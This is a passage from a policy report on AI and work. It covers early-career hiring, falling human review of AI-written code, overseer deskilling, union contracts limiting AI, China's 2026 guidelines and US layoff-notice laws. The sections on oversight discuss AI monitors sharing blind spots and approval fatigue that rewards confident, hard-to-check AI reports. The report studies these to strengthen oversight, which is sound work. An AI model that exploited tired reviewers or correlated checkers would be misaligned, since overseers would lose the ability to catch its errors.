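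Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, consider remote work a better explanation than AI for changes in early-career hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work on early-career hiring remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

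The timing supports the argument that remote work, rather than AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring, because the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT (Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). The mechanism is also plausible, because beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by working beside them, which is harder from home (The Irish Times' *What if remote working not AI is to blame for weak junior* (2026)). A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026)).

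Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the gap narrowed only from 17.9 points to 15.2, so the two teams disagree even when they use the same measure. One team counts employees at American firms up to mid-2026. The other examines hires and advertisements in four countries up to 2025, so it would miss any effect of AI that appeared in the past year. Remote work and AI may also be linked causes. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that AI could later take over.

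Young people have fewer ways to enter these occupations, but nobody has established that AI is the main reason. A shortage of beginners threatens the future supply of people who can check AI's work whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* recommends redesigning hybrid work to support people early in their careers. That would help a firm that still wants junior staff but struggles to teach them remotely, though it would do little at an insurer that no longer has work for them.

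### When output grows faster than review

Programmers were among the first to use AI on a large scale, and their companies record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

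Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

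Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before but did not write more reviews with comments. An approval without comment may still follow careful reading.

This supports the model's claim that human checking does not keep pace with AI's output, but offers less support for the claim that unchecked work does hidden damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss faults that surface late and code that gradually becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually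 favourable to AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may change more slowly.

Evidence from open-source software on how often people check AI's work is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A subset of heavy users may therefore account for much of the decline.

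Reviewers may also be scrutinizing the wrong changes most closely. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Experienced reviewers would be most useful for checking newcomers' changes, because a newcomer can now submit a convincing change to a program they understand poorly.

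### Skills that fade without use

People who remain overseers may still become worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": when a machine handles all the ordinary cases, its operator is left with the rare and difficult ones, without the practice that would prepare her for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

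They describe how this could happen to someone who supervises an agent all day. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and repeatedly asks her for permission to continue. She develops approval fatigue and stops paying close attention. As she does less of the work herself, she loses her sense of what a normal case looks like and the skill to take over. She may start taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow the plan it has displayed.

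Her fatigue could then affect the agent. Developers often train AI on people's approvals, so if a tired overseer approves any report that is confident and easy to skim, training rewards that style. Later versions would be harder to oversee, even though nobody intended it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes better alignment will replace human oversight, because one common way to align a system depends on the judgement of the people who are worn out by overseeing it.

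Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research and reports no trial of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is preliminary, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study measured connectivity during the task, so it does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or workload could explain part of the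 drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

In the claims office, this danger develops faster than the Missing Junior Loop. If adjusters only approved what the agents proposed, the insurer could lose much of its ability to check the agents' work, even if it kept all forty adjusters and hired new ones every year.

### Whether AI could do the checking

One objection is that AI will learn to check AI. The software company already relies on automated reviewers, with no visible rise in reversals, and the AI laboratories use automated monitors for most of their agents' actions. Catalini and colleagues reply that a system and its checker are likely to share blind spots if they have similar designs and learned from similar data. The checker would then approve the errors that the first system tends to make, and firms would see cheap checks and high approval rates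 while errors accumulated. Their model includes a "correlation penalty" that makes alignment decay faster under AI checking, but they assume that this penalty is large and do not measure it.

The earlier example helps to judge how much the reply proves. Suppose an AI check costs 10 cents and 50 of every 1,000 settlements are wrong. The checker catches 36 of these and misses 14, including 10 because it shares a blind spot with the first system. Each claim then costs society an average of $15.10 ($1.10 for the two AI systems and $14 in losses), compared with $21 with a human checker who never errs. Adding a person to the AI check would cost another $20 per claim to prevent $14 in losses. The AI checker would need to catch only about 60% of errors to match the total cost of using a perfect human checker.

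Shared blind spots alone therefore do not make human checking worthwhile on every task. They matter more when the errors they hide are expensive. If each of the 10 hidden errors cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, a claim would cost $105.10 with the AI checker alone and $21.10 with a human who caught whatever it missed. Hidden errors could well be the expensive ones, because nothing stops them from recurring and every insurer using the same model may make them at once.

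The insurer would also have to know how many errors its AI checker was missing, which it couldn't learn from the checker itself. People could find out by settling a small sample of claims themselves, without seeing the AI's answer, to avoid automation bias. Checking 2% of claims this way at $20 each would add 40 cents to the average cost of a claim. A small sample might miss rare errors, but it would reveal a kind of error that the checker often missed.

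The objection holds for much routine checking, but not for the checks a firm uses to find out whether its other checks work. Catalini and colleagues partly protect their conclusion by how they define verification. They reclassify a check as execution once software can run it by itself, so any remaining verification is always human, but the definition doesn't establish how much will remain.

Checking AI's work may provide very little employment. Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 claims a week and each check takes fifteen minutes. Checking every claim would take 250 hours, or about six full-time adjusters. Checking 2% would take five hours, less than a day's work for one person. Either way, most of the office's forty workers would have no checking to do. Catalini and colleagues expect a shrinking number of people to answer for the results, with the best experts gathered in a few large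 firms that can insure them. They contrast their model with one by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which people still earn wages but labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Even if verification becomes as scarce and valuable as they predict, labour's share could still fall towards zero if few enough people do that work.

If the insurer depended on six people to find expensive errors, those six would have real leverage. They might use it on behalf of the other thirty-four, but nothing in the model gives them a reason to.

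### Training and keeping overseers

Technical oversight therefore depends on labour policy to supply people who can do it. European law requires overseers to be competent, but the requirement alone does not train them, and an insurer that trains beginners may lose them to a rival that doesn't. It is mostly managers who decide how many trainees a firm hires, how it measures their work and whether it lets them practise, and engineers cannot overrule them. Several proposals address these decisions, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

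Rotation moves overseers between different tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it together with breaks and shifts, because these limit fatigue even when tired people don't notice their judgement failing. They base this on long-standing research into human attention, but cite no trial with people who supervise AI agents. In the Polish study, doctors still performed some examinations without AI, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. Occasional unaided work may therefore not be enough if working with AI the rest of the time weakens the habit of looking.

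Regular practice without AI would be more deliberate. Adjusters might spend a tenth of their time settling old claims unaided and then compare their answers with what happened. That would leave less of their paid time for checking, so the $20 check would cost about $22, and the insurer would choose to check only if it bore at least 44% of the loss, up from 40%. The added cost is modest, but an employer under pressure may still cut the practice first because its benefit appears years later. Evidence that skills fade supports the idea indirectly but doesn't show how much practice would preserve them. A firm would have to find that out by testing its staff, for instance with planted errors.

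Beginners need something different, since they have no skill to preserve. Traditional apprentices accepted low wages in return for training, and their routine work helped pay for that training. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, the employer loses its reason to take them on. A paid apprenticeship would require the employer, an industry fund or the state to cover the shortfall. In the earlier example, the claims office would need 3 units of practice a year to replace the lost routine work and keep its experience at 40.

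Catalini and colleagues hope that AI can provide much of this practice through realistic simulations, in which a trainee could meet a hundred kinds of fraud in a month. In their model, however, AI can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the skills that stay scarce are those that people must partly learn from real cases. Simulation could bring a trainee up to the level of existing knowledge, but she would still need supervised work on live claims to go further. The economists argue for such training but do not test it.

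Liability would give firms a reason to pay for all this. In the example, raising the insurer's share of the loss from 30% to 50% would move it from never checking to always checking, if its adjusters catch every error. The support for this is theoretical, and the law might work less neatly in practice. A claimant has to discover an error before she can sue, and a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays for a large one. Liability also creates demand for checkers but doesn't train them. If few experts remain, firms may bid up their pay or turn to AI checkers whose errors nobody can measure. Liability would work best if it began while experienced people were still available to train others.

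Overseers must also be free to object. Mitchell and colleagues would bar anyone who benefits from an output from approving it, and would drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. The software company measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not capture the decline in human review. An adjuster whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a similar reason to approve them. Protecting her from dismissal for stopping a payment would help her more than adding another warning to the screen.

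Most of these measures protect claimants as well as staff, but an insurer could adopt all of them while employing only six well-trained adjusters and two apprentices. The other adjusters would still need another source of income.

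## Union contracts that limit AI: Hollywood writers and American dockworkers

Workers whose employer still needs them can bargain over jobs, pay and the use of AI together. Two American unions have done this. The Writers Guild of America represents film and television writers, and the International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Both went on strike before signing their contracts, which expire in 2030.

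### What the writers won in 2023

Writers feared that studios would produce first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays substantially less than original work (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). The Writers Guild first proposed that AI could not write or rewrite a writer's material. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology (Vice, *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*). The writers then struck for 148 days and returned to work on 27 September 2023. DLA Piper (2023) summarises the deal that ended the strike.

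The agreement published by the Writers Guild of America (2023) has a new Article 72 on generative AI, with these main terms:

- AI is not a "writer", so the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's name for the work it covers.
- A company that gives a writer AI-produced text as the basis for a script must tell her that AI produced it.
- That text can't reduce her pay or her credit, or cost her the "separated rights" that writers keep in original stories.
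- A company can't require a writer to use a program that generates such material, although it can require her to use one that detects plagiarism.
- A writer may use AI if the company consents, and the result then counts as her own work.

The third term removes most of the financial reason to start with an AI draft. Suppose the minimum pay is $100,000 for a full screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite (both figures are invented). Without Article 72, a studio could give a writer an AI-produced screenplay, call her job a rewrite and save $65,000. Under Article 72, it must pay her the full $100,000. If it later hires a second writer to revise her version, that writer gets the $35,000 rewrite minimum.

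Article 72 still allows a studio to generate AI drafts, compare them and give one to a writer, who then starts from a plot they didn't devise. It requires studios to disclose AI use only to the writer, although Bharat Ramamurti writes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that the deal made them disclose it to the public.

The right to refuse AI is also limited. A studio can't require writers to use AI as a condition of employment, but Article 72 doesn't stop a producer from preferring a writer who delivers in three weeks with AI to one who needs eight without it. Henerson (2026), in the Guild's magazine, recalls that studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared.

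Another part of the 2023 deal limits that kind of saving. The studios agreed to hire a minimum number of writers, such as five for a season of 7 to 12 episodes and six for a longer one (Writers Guild of America, 2023). A studio whose writers worked twice as fast with AI would still have to hire the minimum number, but it could employ them for fewer weeks or make fewer series.

### The 2026 renewal

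The Guild and the studios reached a new agreement in April 2026 without a strike. It runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual, and 90.4% of the 4,738 members who voted approved it, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026).

The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) keeps the AI terms of 2023 and adds a requirement that a company notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work for training AI. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

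A studio has to give this notice only if an unaffiliated company pays to license the scripts and uses them to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained its own model on its own scripts would not have to give notice. The Guild could ask about such a model at the AI meetings it has been able to request twice a year since 2023, but those meetings can be confidential. The new clause also does not settle whether writers get any of the licensing money. The Guild still reserves the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

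The writers' priority in 2026 was health insurance. The studios agreed to pay an extra $280 million into the health fund over four years, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). Most minimum rates will rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, or 10.9% in all. In return, writers will pay more towards their insurance. From July 2027 they will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for it, 15% more than when the deal was made.

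The fund was short of money partly because fewer writers had jobs. John August, who co-chaired the Guild's negotiating committee, said members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike while the industry was shrinking (Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026)). In that position, the Guild couldn't threaten to strike as convincingly as it could in 2023, which may help explain why it gained so little on AI.

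There is little public evidence on whether studios comply. The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members updated on 13 November, asks writers to report any request to use AI and any AI-produced material they receive. Its list of the Guild's actions includes court briefs, letters to studio heads and support for several bills, but no grievance or arbitration ruling under Article 72. Studios may be obeying the contract, but the Guild could also be missing violations, because a writer who receives an unlabelled AI draft has little to report.

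### Writers' employment since the strike

Television writing jobs fell 42%, from 3,138 in the 2022–23 season to 1,819 in 2023–24, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Writer Employment Snapshot*. The number of series fell from 362 to 228. At the earlier average of 8.7 writing jobs per series, 228 series would have provided 1,976 jobs, so the smaller number of series accounts for about 88% of the loss. The average fell only to 8.0, and it should have dropped much more if AI had let studios make the same shows with far fewer writers.

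The Guild blames the decline of cable television, a retreat from streaming series, and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, which shortened the season. Later figures suggest the contraction lasted. There were nearly 45% fewer television episodes in 2025 than in 2019, according to BroadwayWorld's *Women In Film and ReFrame Report Finds Women Remain Underrepresented*. About 27% fewer members of the Guild's western branch reported any earnings in 2025 than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a short summary of a Deadline report.

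Production has also moved abroad. In a study commissioned by seven entertainment unions, the consultancy EY found that the American share of the major studios' spending fell from 94% to 64% for television and from 74% to 42% for film between 1999 and 2024 (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. share of studio TV spending fell from 94% to 64%* (2026)). The unions want a federal tax credit, so they have an interest in a large figure. Most of the period came before generative AI.

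The contract therefore sets a price for writers' work without guaranteeing that anyone will buy it. Some writers now sell their skills to AI developers. Ruth Fowler, a writer and showrunner, took roughly 20 contracts in eight months to rate chatbot answers and test AI systems, according to Dagens' *Hollywood writers are training the AI*. Some were advertised at up to $150 an hour, but she also described unpaid tests and projects that vanished after a little work. Her case resembles the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts help train the systems that reduce demand for them. Article 72 can't prevent this because her new employers never signed the contract.

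### What the dockworkers won

The dockworkers' contract restricts the machines themselves. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association struck on 1 October 2024 and closed container ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with a pay offer from the United States Maritime Alliance, the employers' group. The two sides settled the rules on automation in January 2025, and members ratified the contract in February. The contract raises base pay from $39 an hour to $63 over six years, an increase of about 62%, and runs until 30 September 2030.

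The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment only through a joint process that settles staffing and job protection. Press reports said the deal guarantees at least one union job for each semi-automated crane an employer adds.

That guarantee could save many jobs. Dennis Daggett, then the union's executive vice-president, argued during the negotiations that container-stacking cranes in the yard already did about 95% of their work without an operator. If each crane needed a person only 5% of the time, one operator could in theory serve 20 cranes, though in practice some would need attention at the same moment. A rule of one worker per crane would keep 20 jobs where two or three workers might be enough.

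Employers say such rules slow trade. They argue that modern cranes let a port handle more containers on the same land, which brings in more ships and more work for union members. They could also point to the World Bank's Container Port Performance Index, which compares how long ships spend in port and usually ranks American ports well behind the leading ports of Asia and the Middle East.

The index is weak evidence for automation, however. Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union and some terminals are automated, ranked near the bottom in several recent editions, largely because of congestion. McKinsey, a consultancy, reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15% to 35% but also lowered their productivity by 7% to 15%. Newer terminals may do better. Still, these figures are consistent with the union's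 reply that employers gain mainly by paying fewer people, and that ports can get faster without removing workers. Employers have a stronger case that automation lowers costs than that it speeds up ports, and shippers and consumers pay part of the cost of keeping the jobs.

### Why the threat to strike works, and when it fails

Each union protected both jobs and authority in one contract because it could stop production and knew how the work was done. The Guild knew that studios could save money by paying a rewrite fee instead of a screenplay fee, so it wrote its clause to remove that difference, whereas an outsider might have written a rule against "replacing writers with AI". The dockworkers knew how little of a crane's cycle needed an operator, so they asked for jobs per crane.

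Strikes cost port employers and studios different amounts because studios can work around them more easily. A ship can't unload in New York if nobody works the port, and sending it to another coast is slow and expensive. A studio can show old films and finished series for months, or shoot in another country. This probably helps explain why the dockworkers won a pay offer in three days while the writers stayed out for 148. Writers' total earnings fell by about 32% in 2023, to $1.29 billion, according to TheWrap's *Writers' Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of 'Peak TV'* (2024), although the industry's contraction had also begun by then.

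The invented claims office shows how AI weakens the threat of a strike. Suppose a strike by all forty adjusters costs the insurer $1 million a day, and they can afford to stay out for 20 days. They demand limits on AI that would cost the insurer $8 million over the life of the contract. Refusing could cost the insurer up to $20 million, so it has good reason to agree.

Now suppose agents can settle three quarters of the claims during a strike. The loss falls to $250,000 a day, or $5 million in total, and the insurer does better to refuse. With these figures, the threat of a strike is no longer enough to make the insurer agree once agents can handle 60% of the work. The threshold would be higher if the remaining claims were the most valuable ones, or if customers left because of the dispute. But the adjusters would still do better to bargain early.

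An early contract preserves workers' leverage only if it restricts the technology that would make a strike harmless to employers. The dockworkers' ban on full automation does this, since ports will still need dockworkers when the contract expires. The writers' agreement protects writers less, because studios may keep developing AI that writes scripts as long as they pay the human writers they hire. If that AI is good enough by 2030, the Guild will negotiate from a weaker position even if every studio has obeyed Article 72.

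A contract also binds only those who sign it. If the adjusters win a ban on AI agents, a rival without a union can still use them to undercut the insurer, and the forty could lose their work despite the ban. Ports are partly protected from this because cargo for the East Coast has few other ways in, but insurance claims can be handled anywhere with a data connection.

Most American workers have no such contract. Ramamurti notes that only 6% of private-sector workers belong to unions, and cites Brookings Institution research showing that union membership is disproportionately low in the sectors most exposed to AI. Union members may also protect themselves at the expense of people who have yet to enter the trade, since a promise of no layoffs does not help newcomers.

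### Proposals to reach other workers

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, published principles on AI. The federation called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, transparency, better training and a role for workers in AI research and development. It also wanted governments to favour responsible uses of AI when they buy technology. The principles would extend the writers' and dockworkers' approach to other occupations, but most of them depend on legislation or on employers who agree to bargain, and a non-union adjuster could not enforce any of them.

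Ramamurti suggests bargaining across a whole industry, which would deal with cheaper rivals. His model is California's Fast Food Council, where representatives of workers and employers can set binding standards on pay, conditions and safety. A similar council for insurance could require every insurer in the state to keep a minimum number of adjusters per thousand claims. Insurers could then no longer undercut one another by dismissing adjusters, though claims could still move to other states. Employers would also have reason to contest every number the council set.

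A more modest proposal would give workers at firms with 500 or more employees a right to notice and consultation before the firm introduces AI. Such firms employ a little over half of American private-sector workers, so the right would reach far more people than union contracts do. The forty adjusters would learn about the agents before they arrived and could point out which claims the agents were likely to misjudge, but management would not have to change its plans. Automation could also take a firm below the threshold. An insurer with 520 employees that replaced 35 adjusters would have 485 left and might not have to consult them about the next round, unless the law counted the staff it had before automation.

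Germany has a stronger version. Employees at workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with management. The employer must inform the council about planned AI systems and discuss their effects on the work. The employer also needs the council's consent for technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. This addresses a weakness of consultation alone, in which only the employer understands the system.

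These rights also have limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court held that the works council's right over monitoring did not apply because the employer could not see what staff typed. A system can therefore greatly change people's work without the council having a veto.

Research suggests that consultation affects how firms adopt technology more than whether they do. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) compared workplaces across Europe and found that those with employee representation used more advanced technology, such as robots and data analytics. This is evidence that consultation does not simply block new machines. One plausible reason is that workers cooperate more readily when they have a say in the terms. In Norway, according to Ramamurti,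 labour groups have supported automation in return for guarantees on training, wages or moves to new jobs.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that German workers in industries that adopted robots often stayed with their employer and took on new tasks. New jobs in services offset the losses in manufacturing, but young people entering the labour market bore most of the adjustment. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of works councils, though the result is what one would expect from institutions that represent people who already have jobs.

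Other evidence suggests that consultation has small effects. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed research on worker representation in company boardrooms and workplaces, and found mostly zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. German councils also operate alongside industry-wide pay agreements and strong dismissal laws, which give employers a reason to retrain staff. An American employer that had to consult its adjusters but could dismiss them the following week would have much less reason to take their advice.

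## China's 2026 employment guidelines and American layoff-notice laws

A government can also try to slow the replacement of workers without waiting for unions and employers to agree on terms. The General Office of China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued guidelines with this aim on 16 October 2026 and published them a week later. American lawmakers have mostly asked employers to announce or count the jobs that AI replaces, but have left them free to replace those jobs.

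### What the Chinese guidelines require

The guidelines contain 18 tasks, many of which concern training and new AI occupations. A few deal with how quickly AI replaces workers. They give priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and call for caution about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. They also provide for employment-risk assessments of some AI projects and propose an "unemployment buffer period", during which a company introducing AI on a large scale would warn affected workers and help them move to other work.

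Press accounts differ on whether companies have to do any of this. The opening summary of NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights* says companies "must" assess job losses and notify employees, but the article itself describes a recommendation. *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, uses both "require" and "encourage" for the buffer period.

The Chinese clause reproduced in IT之家's *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应* encourages (*guli*) companies to "explore" a buffer period, but sets no minimum length and no penalty. EFE's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) also reports that the guidelines contain no general obligations or deadlines for companies.

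The risk assessment is a firmer instruction, but it applies to fewer projects than the headlines suggest. According to *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026), it covers projects that could significantly affect jobs in areas with market-access requirements, where the state controls who may operate. The assessment would form part of the official review of a project, so technical feasibility would no longer be the only test (朱, 2026, *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好*). If the invented insurer were Chinese, it would need a licence to sell insurance, but it might install its claims agents as ordinary software and never submit a project for review.

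The guidelines can still matter despite their weak legal force. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* reports that they call on local governments to carry out the measures according to local conditions. A company that depends on those governments for permits or loans may treat encouragement as an order, while a small firm may ignore it. Stricter rules could follow. In *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, from the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, Xu Tianchen, an economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, did not rule out future guidance on layoffs.

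### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Chinese workers have firmer protection under the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008. The law lets an employer dismiss a worker if "objective circumstances" have changed so much that the two sides can no longer carry out the contract, and they have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer must pay severance and give either a month's notice or an extra month's pay. Some employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

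An arbitration commission in Beijing rejected the argument in a case that the city's labour authority published in December 2025. A man surnamed Liu collected map data by hand for a technology company. The company switched to automated collection using AI, closed his unit and dismissed him. The commission reasoned that the provision covers events outside an employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a forced relocation, but this company had chosen AI to stay competitive. It ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company could not make Liu bear the risk of that choice. The commission suggested that employers in this position first negotiate with employees, retrain them or transfer them.

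The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar result in a case it publicised in spring 2026. A man surnamed Zhou checked the quality of AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month. His employer decided that AI could do much of this work and offered him a lower-ranking job at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed him when he refused. The court found that replacement by AI had not made his contract impossible to perform, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

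Neither ruling forbids employers to replace people with AI. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow them, although published model cases influence later decisions. The same law has a separate provision for mass layoffs, which lists "major technological innovation" as a ground if cuts are still necessary after the employer has changed people's contracts. It applies when an employer dismisses at least 20 people or a tenth of its staff. The employer must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, hear their opinions and report its plan to the labour authority. An insurer might therefore find it legally easier to replace forty adjusters than one. It could also let some fixed-term contracts expire.

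The usual remedy is severance, normally one month's pay for each year of service. An unlawful dismissal doubles it unless the worker asks for the job back and can still do it. An adjuster who has worked for ten years and earns 10,000 yuan a month would receive 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if her dismissal was unlawful. If replacing her with AI saved the insurer 8,000 yuan a month, it would recover the extra 100,000 in about a year. The rulings make replacement more expensive and strengthen her position when she negotiates her departure, but an employer that expects large savings can still afford to replace her.

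### What American employers would have to disclose

California's SB 951, which Newsom signed in the same session as the law on human review of AI-driven dismissals, adds to an existing duty to warn of mass layoffs. Employers must already give 60 days' written notice before closing or relocating a workplace that has employed at least 75 people in the past year, or laying off 50 or more people there within 30 days. From 1 January 2027, if automation causes the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must add details about the jobs and the technology, according to the National Law Review. It must also contain the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement."

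According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, an earlier draft would have required 90 days' notice and the employer's reasons for adopting the technology, but the signed law requires neither. The law also wouldn't cover the hypothetical claims office if the insurer dismissed all forty adjusters and kept the rest of the site open, because forty is below the threshold of 50. An insurer that dismissed 45 people in March and another 45 in May wouldn't have to give notice under California law either, although federal law might add the two rounds together.

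New York's AI Labor Information Act would collect annual figures and count jobs that employers never fill. The legislature passed it in June 2026. As of 22 July, Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, first proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped the tax because she had no clear answer when people asked where the money would go.

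U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would have companies report to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Another Senate bill, S. 3339, would rely on existing surveys and voluntary reports.

| | California's SB 951 | New York's AI Labor Information Act | Warner and Hawley's bill |
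|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Workplaces with at least 75 people | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies |
| When | 60 days before a mass layoff, relocation or closure | By 1 March each year | Every quarter |
| Link to AI | Automation is the whole cause or a substantial part of it | AI is the whole cause or any part of it | Job change is substantially due to AI |
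| Main contents | Number, occupation and location of jobs lost; functions automated; type of technology | Estimates of people displaced or hired and hours changed; unfilled positions; tasks AI performs; human oversight | People laid off, hired or retrained; unfilled positions |

Newsom's Executive Order N-6-26 prepares for further measures but imposes nothing on private employers. It tells state agencies to recommend changes to the notice law and to use unemployment insurance data to build a public dashboard of AI's effects. The state's employment department must report twice a year until the end of 2027 on what businesses say about technology and hiring. Other agencies are to study severance pay, subsidised jobs, worker ownership and how union contracts deal with new technology.

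### How an employer can leave AI out of the explanation

All three American measures rely on the employer to say why jobs disappeared. Suppose the insurer installs AI agents, loses customers over the next six months, and then dismisses forty adjusters and twenty clerks. It could attribute the layoff to falling sales, a reorganisation, or the need to save money for new computers, and each explanation might be partly true. The analysis on Mondaq notes that the choice between such explanations could determine an employer's legal duties, and advises employers to word their statements carefully.

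Experience in New York suggests that many companies will not report automation as a cause of layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a question about automation to its layoff-notice form. Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies had filed notices by early 2026 and that none had cited automation as a cause. Some may have had nothing to report, but the form gave companies no incentive to disclose it.

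Employers are sometimes more willing to mention AI to investors. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. The tracking firm SkillSyncer counted 267 layoff events by 1 July 2026 and found that 56% of the announcements cited AI or automation as a contributing cause. In a Gallup poll published in June, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because SkillSyncer counted announcements that cited AI as any part of the cause and Gallup counted workers who considered it the main one. Executives may also exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, and workers may not know what persuaded management to reorganise.

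New York's wider test would count any contribution by AI, making it harder for employers to answer "none" but also grouping very different cases together. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that employers would report inconsistently because most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them. If the agents helped the insurer do without sixty people after its sales fell, one manager might report sixty displaced workers and another twenty. The bill's penalty for failing to report is up to $500 a day, or at most $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily afford.

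As a partial check, a state could use payroll records to compare employment at firms that adopt AI with employment at similar firms that don't, without asking employers for their motives. The dashboard in Newsom's order is closer to this approach, though unemployment claims alone would miss people whom firms never hired.

### What delay buys

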